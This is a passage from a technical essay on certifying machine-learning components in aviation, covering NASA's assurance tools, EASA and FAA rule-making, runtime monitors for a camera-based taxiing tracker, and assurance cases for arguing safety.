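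His team's remedy was to split the video into blocks of time. In the example, engineers could cut the recording into 20 blocks of 300 frames and keep four for testing. The first and last frames of a test block could still be next to training frames, so the engineers would also discard 50 frames from each end. This would leave 800 test frames, all more than five seconds from any training frame.

Longer blocks separate the two sets better, but there are fewer of them to divide, so one set might get all the shadows or all the bends. The team therefore adjusted the size and choice of blocks to make the sets as independent as possible while keeping their statistics similar.

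Splitting by blocks only reduces the problem, because both sets still come from the same camera on the same day, and the frames within a test block resemble each other. By the 3/n rule, if 800 independent frames produced no errors, the true error rate would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. If each block amounts to one sample, there are only four samples, and the exact bound is 53%. The right bound is probably between the two, so engineers shouldn't report 800 frames as 800 independent trials.

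### When service differs from training

Brat disagreed with the EASA draft about generalisation. In it, EASA asked applicants for "quantifiable generalisation guarantees" and suggested methods that assumed training, test and service data all come from the same distribution. Brat thought this was probably true of one of EASA's examples, which predicted climb and descent rates, because real flights provide large amounts of similar data. He did not expect it to hold for identifying runways, spotting debris on them or following a path, which was his team's case study. In such cases, he said, the assumption would make engineers far too confident.

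His team instead built a series of test sets, each further from the training data than the last, and looked at how quickly performance fell. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a path-following network scores 97% on the same path an hour later, 94% in a different month and 70% on an unfamiliar path. Engineers could then limit its use to paths it was trained on. They would have missed the drop if they had used only a single test set from the original video.

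This is a better test for perception, but it produces a measurement, whereas the draft required a guarantee. It covers only the kinds of change that somebody chose to test, so a gentle decline in performance across seasons doesn't show how the network will perform with a dirty lens. Engineers also need a measure of distance that matches what makes a picture difficult for the network. The results can't be combined into an overall error rate without further data on how often the aircraft will meet conditions as unfamiliar as those in the hardest set.

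The 2024 memorandum, which Brat co-wrote, stays closer to EASA's approach. It keeps the same-distribution condition, although it describes conditions in service as "rarely exactly identical" to those during development. Agogino and colleagues treat this difference as a matter of robustness, which they define as keeping the intended behaviour when inputs vary within set bounds. Someone still has to decide how wide those bounds should be. EASA has since managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, on generalisation, robustness and whether data are complete and representative.

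### Matching EASA's objectives to NASA's tools

Most of the 2021 talk went through EASA's draft objective by objective, with a column for related NASA work. These are some of the entries:

| What the draft asked of the applicant | NASA work listed |
|---|---|
| Validate each requirement | FRET's realizability check |
| Record the input space that guides data selection | blank |
| Make sure the labels are correct | blank |
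| Verify and validate the data | nearest-neighbour network, independent data sets, SysAI |
| Check the trained model against its requirements | Prophecy |
| Evaluate the trained model on the test data | blank |
| Analyse the model's robustness | MARGInS, SysAI, Prophecy |
| Assess differences between training and verification hardware | blank |
| Record operational data to explain behaviour later | RACE |

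SysAI is a statistical tool that looks for regions where a system's behaviour varies most. The slides list Yuning He as its contact. It grew out of MARGInS, an earlier set of testing libraries. RACE, Peter Mehlitz's framework for monitoring airspace systems, processes live data streams. The nearest-neighbour network shows which training pictures led to a classification, so it can expose a wrong label.

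The summary tables leave seven of the ten data management objectives blank, compared with three of the 12 on the learning process. A blank means only that the slides name no NASA work for that objective, and some objectives, such as evaluating a model on test data, are routine and need no special tool. Still, the tables indicate that NASA had much more to offer for analysing a trained network than for collecting and labelling the data behind it.

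Some of the filled entries are also weaker than others. SysAI or Prophecy appears beside six of the 12 learning objectives, but the slides list both as "not available yet". The entry for identifying the people who would interact with the system contains only the note that "NASA is funding work".

Brat acknowledged that FRET lacked probabilistic requirements and that there was only early work on measuring neural network coverage. The team planned that summer to explore Prophecy's patterns as a way to measure it.

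The third, more basic gap was how to characterise failures in machine learning and represent its faults, which the slides list under "No work yet but identified as a need". NASA's fmdtools simulates how a fault spreads through a design, but someone first has to describe the fault. Engineers know that a valve can stick open or closed, but they have no such list of faults for a neural network. Another NASA project was extracting types of failure from safety reports, but according to the slides, no such reports exist for AI-based systems.

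NASA has made some progress on all three. According to *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, Brat's slides from the project's closing workshop, users could write probabilistic requirements in FRET by April 2025. The work on coverage led to tests based on rules extracted from the network. On faults, the 2024 memorandum defines a failure as an output whose error exceeds the bound in the requirement. Engineers can use this definition to count failures, but not to predict what form they will take.

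### Links with the rule-makers

Agogino and colleagues say they want the project to inform the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as it develops guidance and the industry as it writes standards. Morris and Brat describe "careful modifications" to two existing standards, ARP4754B, which covers developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, which covers assessing their safety. Their published abstract doesn't specify the changes or report that the standards bodies adopted them.

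The main route into new standards was a joint committee on AI that SAE International, a US-based standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE created in 2019. The American half is called G-34 and the European half WG-114. Brat reported that NASA took an active part in G-34's meetings and gave the group "specific inputs" on describing an operational design domain through data, the subject of the 2023 paper by Kaakai and Pai. Pai did this work for NASA, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page names Kaakai, of Thales, as one of the European group's two chairs. This is the best-documented contribution from Brat's project to a standard. The committee's slides describe the draft as the work of people "too many to name", and the documentation doesn't show how much of NASA's material the committee kept.

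Brat's team also worked with Trung Pham, the FAA's chief adviser on machine learning, on guidelines that the FAA or G-34 had drafted. Pham's *Roadmap to AI/ML at the FAA* (2023) quotes an advisory subcommittee that welcomed the FAA's work with NASA on the 2045 vision for autonomy, a report whose first author is Brat.

The memorandum's list of evidence was itself "inspired by" the FAA's policy work, and several of the memorandum's definitions draw on EASA's guidance and the committee's draft standard. So if the final rules resemble the memorandum, that alone won't show that NASA shaped them. No document described here shows a regulator adopting a specific proposal of Brat's.

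There is more evidence that people used the tools. The closing slides list Boeing, GE and Lockheed among the industrial users, and the FAA as a user of several tools, including FRET and SysAI. Most entries give only an organisation's name, but a few have more detail. For example, GE built AdaStress, which searches simulations for the most likely route to a failure, into its own testing tools. The entries include no case of a regulator accepting a tool's results as evidence for certifying an aircraft.

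### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA is furthest along with formal rules, though they aren't final. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal sets general specifications for AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

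A proposed third issue of the concept paper that Brat discussed, from June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which there may be no human present. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August.

EASA's view of data is now close to the one in the memorandum. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) said that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. EASA suggested that regulators ask how applicants selected and labelled their data, and how they will detect data drift after deployment. The question about drift is relevant to Brat's objection because it allows for conditions in service that come to differ from the training data.

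The FAA has principles but less detailed guidance. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, states that the industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI". It tells developers to use existing rules unless they prove inadequate, to begin with low-risk uses, and to treat static ("learned") systems separately from adaptive ("learning") ones. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA also expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026), a US paper on the FAA's approach to AI, doesn't mention this statement and is mostly about using AI to analyse safety data.

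In practice, the FAA has worked case by case. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, reported on an industry panel where Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace described taking the company's first certifiable machine-learned component to the FAA. Collins chose a modest function, calculating the best cruising altitude, to test the certification path. Ford said that more than a year's work with the FAA "proved it could be done". His account weakens Morris and Brat's doubt about whether any path exists, at least for simple functions, but it does little to settle the question for cameras, where the data are much harder to check.

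The joint committee's standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to give applicants a common process, but it is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) slides reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE still lists the standard as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.

Its first edition will cover only supervised models that don't adapt in service, and only up to level C, the level for major failures. A camera that guides a landing without a pilot to check it would probably need a higher level, and so be excluded. This is one of the functions for which Brat's questions about data matter most.

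The draft also states how a network's performance relates to safety objectives, a question the memorandum leaves open. According to the committee's slides, safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Applicants will therefore have to justify each threshold by showing how the network's errors would affect the aircraft, which the table of error rates in the TaxiNet analysis was meant to do.

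## Runtime monitors and assurance cases

Even a network that meets its thresholds will sometimes be wrong in service. Engineers can limit the harm by checking the network while the aircraft operates and switching to something simpler when a check fails. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, call this arrangement runtime assurance, meaning monitoring plus a response that it triggers. Their design puts four functions around the learned one:

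- Input assurance checks that the monitor and the backup receive trusted data, and the right data.
- The monitor compares the learned function's inputs, outputs or internal calculations with stated properties.
- The switching logic disconnects the learned function when the monitor finds a violation, and connects the backup.
- The backup keeps the aircraft safe, though it may do less than the learned function.

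Software researchers call this pattern Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it too, again with a backup that must be simple enough to verify but need not match the learned controller's abilities.

Brat and Pai cite the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on military aircraft as one precedent. It detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and steers the aircraft onto a safe path. This shows that the mechanism can work in service, but the system's task is easier in that it only has to determine whether the aircraft is about to crash, not whether the pilot has read a picture correctly.

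### A fault while taxiing

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) presents a monitor for a learned centreline tracker much like TaxiNet, which they ran in a flight simulator. Their example fault is dirt or an insect on the camera lens.

The team did part of the work before the aircraft moved, using the statistical tool SysAI to place black squares on the camera picture and map where they made the tracker fail. The squares made little difference in many places, but they were dangerous near the horizon and, less obviously, close to the front wheel.

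If an insect lands on the lens during taxiing, a conventional algorithm finds the blocked part of the picture. Other conventional code compares the blockage's position with the map and calculates a risk value. If the value passes a threshold, a monitor called R2U2 checks that the blockage persists and has no other explanation, such as nightfall. R2U2 combines this result with its other checks and sends a verdict to the switch, which disconnects the network. The backup might use dead reckoning, which estimates position from the aircraft's last known position, speed and direction, or it might stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

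The map prevents many false alarms, because a monitor without it would have to react to every spot above a certain size. But He and colleagues give no detection or false alarm rates, so their example illustrates the method but not how well it works.

R2U2, which Johann Schumann works on at Ames, typically checks its properties every second or every tenth of a second. One of them tolerates brief errors in the network's heading estimate, *he*:

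(−10° ≤ he ≤ 10°) ∨ ¬H[2s](he < −10° ∨ he > 10°)

H[2s] means "at every moment in the last two seconds". The check therefore fails only if the estimate has been out of range for two full seconds.

Another of the printed formulas does not match the rule that Brat and his colleagues intend, which is to raise an alarm when a heading error above 10 degrees lasts more than ten seconds. The formula requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until it is at most 8. An error of 9 degrees meets neither condition, so it would set off the alarm immediately.

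Two other NASA tools, Ogma and Copilot, reduce the need to code monitors by hand. Ogma, whose NASA contact is Ivan Perez, takes requirements, including formulas from FRET, and generates a monitor and the code that connects it to the flight software. It can use Copilot, a monitoring language, to produce C code with predictable memory use. According to Agogino and colleagues, Copilot also generates a proof that the C code matches the monitor's specification. That proof would not expose the mistake in the heading rule, because the specification would contain the same mistake.

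Choosing the limits is just as important. One example rule in the 2024 memorandum allows the tracker to operate between 9 am and 2:30 pm. Yet the memorandum reports that performance fell dramatically after about 2 pm, and He and colleagues found the tracker satisfactory only until about 1 pm. A monitor with this rule would permit at least half an hour of operation in light in which the network performs badly.

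### How far the monitor can be trusted

Brat and Pai base their recommendations on four principles. Runtime assurance must itself be highly trusted. Its level of assurance must match the risk of the worst outcome it is meant to prevent, and must not be lower than that of the monitored system. Using runtime assurance does not remove the duty to assure the monitored system.

The last principle conflicts with an earlier NASA contractor report, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (2020). Peterson, DeVore and colleagues studied an automatic landing function for a notional electric aircraft that takes off vertically. They gave the monitor, switch and simpler control software a high assurance level and the advanced landing software a low one. They wrote that, in general, the advanced function might have no assigned level.

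Both reports say the monitor, switch and backup should be assured to the level that the hazard requires, but they disagree about the monitored function. Peterson and colleagues let the monitor reduce what developers must show about that function, possibly to nothing. Brat and Pai say developers must still assure it, because doing so gives further protection against hazardous interactions between the parts. Brat and Pai don't say whether a monitor could justify a somewhat lower assurance level, so the reports conflict most clearly over whether the function can have no assurance level at all.

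Brat and Pai direct their argument at an industry standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which offers runtime assurance "as an alternative to design-time assurance". They note that the standard also tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor design. In their view, developers need assurance objectives to judge whether a design is poor.

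The contractors counted 848 software activities with runtime assurance and 880 without, an initial reduction of less than 4%. They expected larger savings from later updates, estimating up to a seven-fold reduction, because developers could change the advanced software without verifying the monitor again. But they had not measured the effort needed to define the monitor's boundaries, which they wrote would be substantial. Their backup also relied on a highly trained pilot, so the study provides little evidence about aircraft with nobody on board to take over.

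Brat and Pai take a safer position, conceding that some assurance questions about machine learning remain unanswered even with runtime assurance. This leaves developers with a problem, because they can't use a monitor to get around the missing evidence described earlier.

### Why independence matters

Suppose a learned function fails once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one failure in 10,000. If the misses are independent of the cause of failure, and the switch and backup always work, the rate of unhandled failures is:

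0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001 per hour, or one in 10 million hours

Now suppose that 1% of the failures also disable the monitor. Those alone give:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per hour, or one in 100,000 hours

The result is about 100 times worse, and a better monitor would hardly help. Even if the monitor caught every failure that didn't also disable it, the rate would still be one in 100,000 hours. To return to roughly the original rate, engineers would have to reduce the shared failures from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

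Brat and Pai therefore require that conditions that make the main function fail must not also disable the monitor or the backup. The dirt detector only partly meets this requirement because it uses the same camera as the network. It can find an insect, but if the camera froze on a clean picture, the detector and the network would both receive the same old image.

Adding a second copy of the network would not solve this. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering and operations, cites experience in nuclear plants, where identical copies of software share the same faults and the established defence is to use different designs. It also notes that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty get worse when inputs differ from the training data, which is when an independent check is most needed. This matters for R2U2 because the 2024 memorandum lets it use unverified signals,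 including the network's own confidence, whereas ASTM's architecture gives the monitor only trusted inputs.

There is a case for relaxing that rule. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue that the limited performance of simple monitors constrains the whole system. They let monitors use the learned component's outputs, but only under conditions they formally show to preserve safety. This is a stronger basis than assuming the network's confidence is reliable, though engineers must still show that those conditions hold in their aircraft.

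### Errors that look normal and backups that come too late

The insect is fairly easy to detect because it leaves a visible mark on the picture. If the network instead mistook a long skid mark for the centreline, its estimates would be wrong but steady and within range. They would pass the range and persistence checks, and the aircraft would smoothly follow the skid mark.

Plausible errors can be common, as TaxiNet still misread the heading in about a quarter of the pictures that passed the Prophecy guard. To catch them, the monitor needs another source of position, such as satellite navigation with a runway map. Brat and his colleagues suggest adding both in a more realistic study. But a satellite position that could be wrong by 3 metres would not reliably reveal a 2-metre steering error.

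Different monitors look for different problems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which uses vision-based landing as its test case, finds that methods from separate research communities each cover only part of the risk. Combining them should help, as long as no single cause makes several of them fail at once.

A correct detection can still come too late. For example, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and heading 10 degrees away from the centreline drifts sideways by 0.87 metres each second. If detection and switching take three seconds, it drifts 2.6 metres. Braking at 1 metre per second squared takes another five seconds and adds 2.2 metres. To stay within a limit of 8 metres to either side, the aircraft must be within about 3.2 metres of the centreline when the fault begins. If the monitor waited ten seconds to rule out a false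 alarm, the aircraft would drift 8.7 metres before it began to brake.

Stopping may also be dangerous, for example halfway across an active runway. Brat and Pai require engineers to verify that the backup is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might activate it. If a state has no safe response, engineers have to keep the aircraft out of it. They might check the camera before the crossing begins, or prohibit the crossing.

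### Connecting evidence to risks

The evidence so far includes proofs, tests, maps of sensitive regions, monitor rules and braking calculations, but someone still has to explain what it shows about safety as a whole. In the paper on V&V costs, Brat argued that DO-178C and DO-333 give credit for formal methods without really connecting the results to specific risks. He wrote that this "creates the potential for misleading safety claims".

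A proof shows that TaxiNet's distance estimate stays within 10 metres, but it establishes little about where the aircraft goes. A certification file that recorded the result only as "formally verified" would omit that limitation.

Brat's remedy is an assurance case, which he defines as a set of claims tied to evidence by a structured argument. The case must justify relying on the system for a stated use in a stated environment. He prefers the term to "safety case" because an assurance case can also cover performance.

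A short case for taxiing might start from a property in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), that the aircraft does not veer off the sides of the runway. The claim would apply to one runway, in daylight, at no more than 5 metres per second. The argument would be that the known ways for the tracker to steer the aircraft off are either rare enough or caught in time:

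| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches dirt that would mislead the tracker | Map of sensitive regions; tests of the dirt detector | Black squares in a simulator behave like real dirt |
| The tracker runs only in suitable light | Success rates at different times of day; tests of the time limit | The clock is a good guide to the light, even under cloud |
| The aircraft can stop before the edge | Braking tests; drift calculation | The surface is dry and the brakes don't depend on the camera |
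| The tracker rarely follows the wrong line | Error rates from labelled pictures | The pictures represent conditions in service |

The last claim is the weakest, and no monitor supports it. Setting out the case this way makes that gap easy to find. The proof about the 10-metre range doesn't directly support any of the four claims, so it can't be counted as evidence that the aircraft stays on the runway.

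AdvoCATE, a tool by Ewen Denney, Pai and colleagues at Ames, stores such arguments as a database with links between the parts. When engineers add a formal result, the tool also records the requirements, assumptions and proof method they used. A reviewer can then see, for example, that a proof about the guidance system assumed correct sensor signals.

The tool also connects the argument to hazards and to barriers, the measures that prevent a hazard or limit its effects. In an example from Brat's closing slides, the hazard is an encounter with a light aircraft, which could lead to a collision or near miss. Controls including a detect-and-avoid system and flight termination lower the likelihood from B ("probable") to D. In the taxiing example, the barriers against a dirty lens would include inspection before departure and the monitor with its backup. The argument would then give the reasons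 for relying on each barrier.

### The risk of favourable evidence

A well-organised argument can still be one-sided. The best-known critique of safety cases is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) by Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who summarised it in a 2014 mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that reviewers have the same bias. Regulators would also need enough expert staff to assess any kind of argument an applicant chose to make. Leveson added that civil aviation has one of the best safety records of any industry, and achieved it with prescriptive rules instead of safety cases.

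*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan called the aircraft's safety case "riddled with errors" and essentially a paperwork exercise. The review also concluded that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss, so both critics and supporters of safety cases can cite it.

Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, replied that prescriptive rules have the same weakness, since they assume that anyone who follows them will be safe. Wilkinson, who helped develop the safety case system for Britain's offshore oil industry, accepted the point about confirmation bias and said the remedy was rigorous challenge by a regulator. Ladkin (2014), in the same mailing-list discussion, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from this bias if it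 is such a big problem. One possible answer is that a fixed list of requirements leaves less room for persuasion. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work on safety cases, called the bias criticism credible but rejected the idea that developers always write the case at the end.

Hawkins proposes looking for challenges at every step of the argument and then having it independently reviewed. A challenge may contradict a claim or undermine the evidence for it. In the taxiing case, a record of the tracker leaving the runway would contradict the main claim. Evidence that real mud blurs a picture instead of blacking it out would undermine the claim about dirt, even if no aircraft had ever left the runway.

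Leveson's objection is strong for ordinary flight software, where prescriptive rules have a long record, but weaker for a camera network, where there is little precedent for such rules. The concern about expertise is harder to answer, since regulators would have to judge unfamiliar arguments about an unfamiliar technology. AdvoCATE can show a reviewer which evidence supports a claim, but someone still has to check for anything the applicant left out.

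### Updating the case in service

Operational data can supply some evidence that developers would not have chosen. Brat's 2017 slides proposed an assurance case that lasts from "cradle to grave" and changes as the system and its environment do. The slides build on a "bow-tie" model, a diagram with the hazardous event in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and barriers in between. For operations, they list monitoring safety performance and "hazard precursors", then updating the barriers and risks.

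Brat's colleagues played a large part in developing dynamic safety cases. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits Denney and co-authors with first presenting them. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) applied runtime measures of confidence to an aviation platform with a learned network, but relied on engineering judgement to choose the responses. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) linked measurements to a system's barriers and used them to revise its risk levels, and a preliminary version was implemented in AdvoCATE. Brat's 2025 slides list the use of safety cases in operations as an extension of the tool.

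One simple way to update the case is to combine the original estimate with new operating data. Suppose the taxiing case assumes that dirt blocks a sensitive part of the lens twice in 1,000 hours, and engineers give that estimate the same weight as 1,000 hours of experience. If dirt then blocks it six times in the next 1,000 hours, the revised estimate is eight in 2,000 hours, or one in 250 hours, twice the original rate. Unless the barriers also turn out to be better than expected, the estimated risk from dirt doubles, and engineers must revisit the claim that depends on it.

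The method works much less well for rare accidents. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each taxi for 500 hours a year would need 200 years to accumulate 10 million hours. Engineers therefore have to track more common warning signs, such as blocked lenses and late switches, and show that these predict accidents.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a procedure for updating an assurance case. When monitor logs or incident reports affect a claim, it is reopened, and engineers decide whether it needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that live data can overwhelm the people maintaining a case, that updating arguments automatically is difficult, and that there are no common standards for these updates. Engineers can at least collect new evidence for a static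 model before they install new weights, but an adaptive system could change during a flight, and the case would then describe a function that is no longer running.
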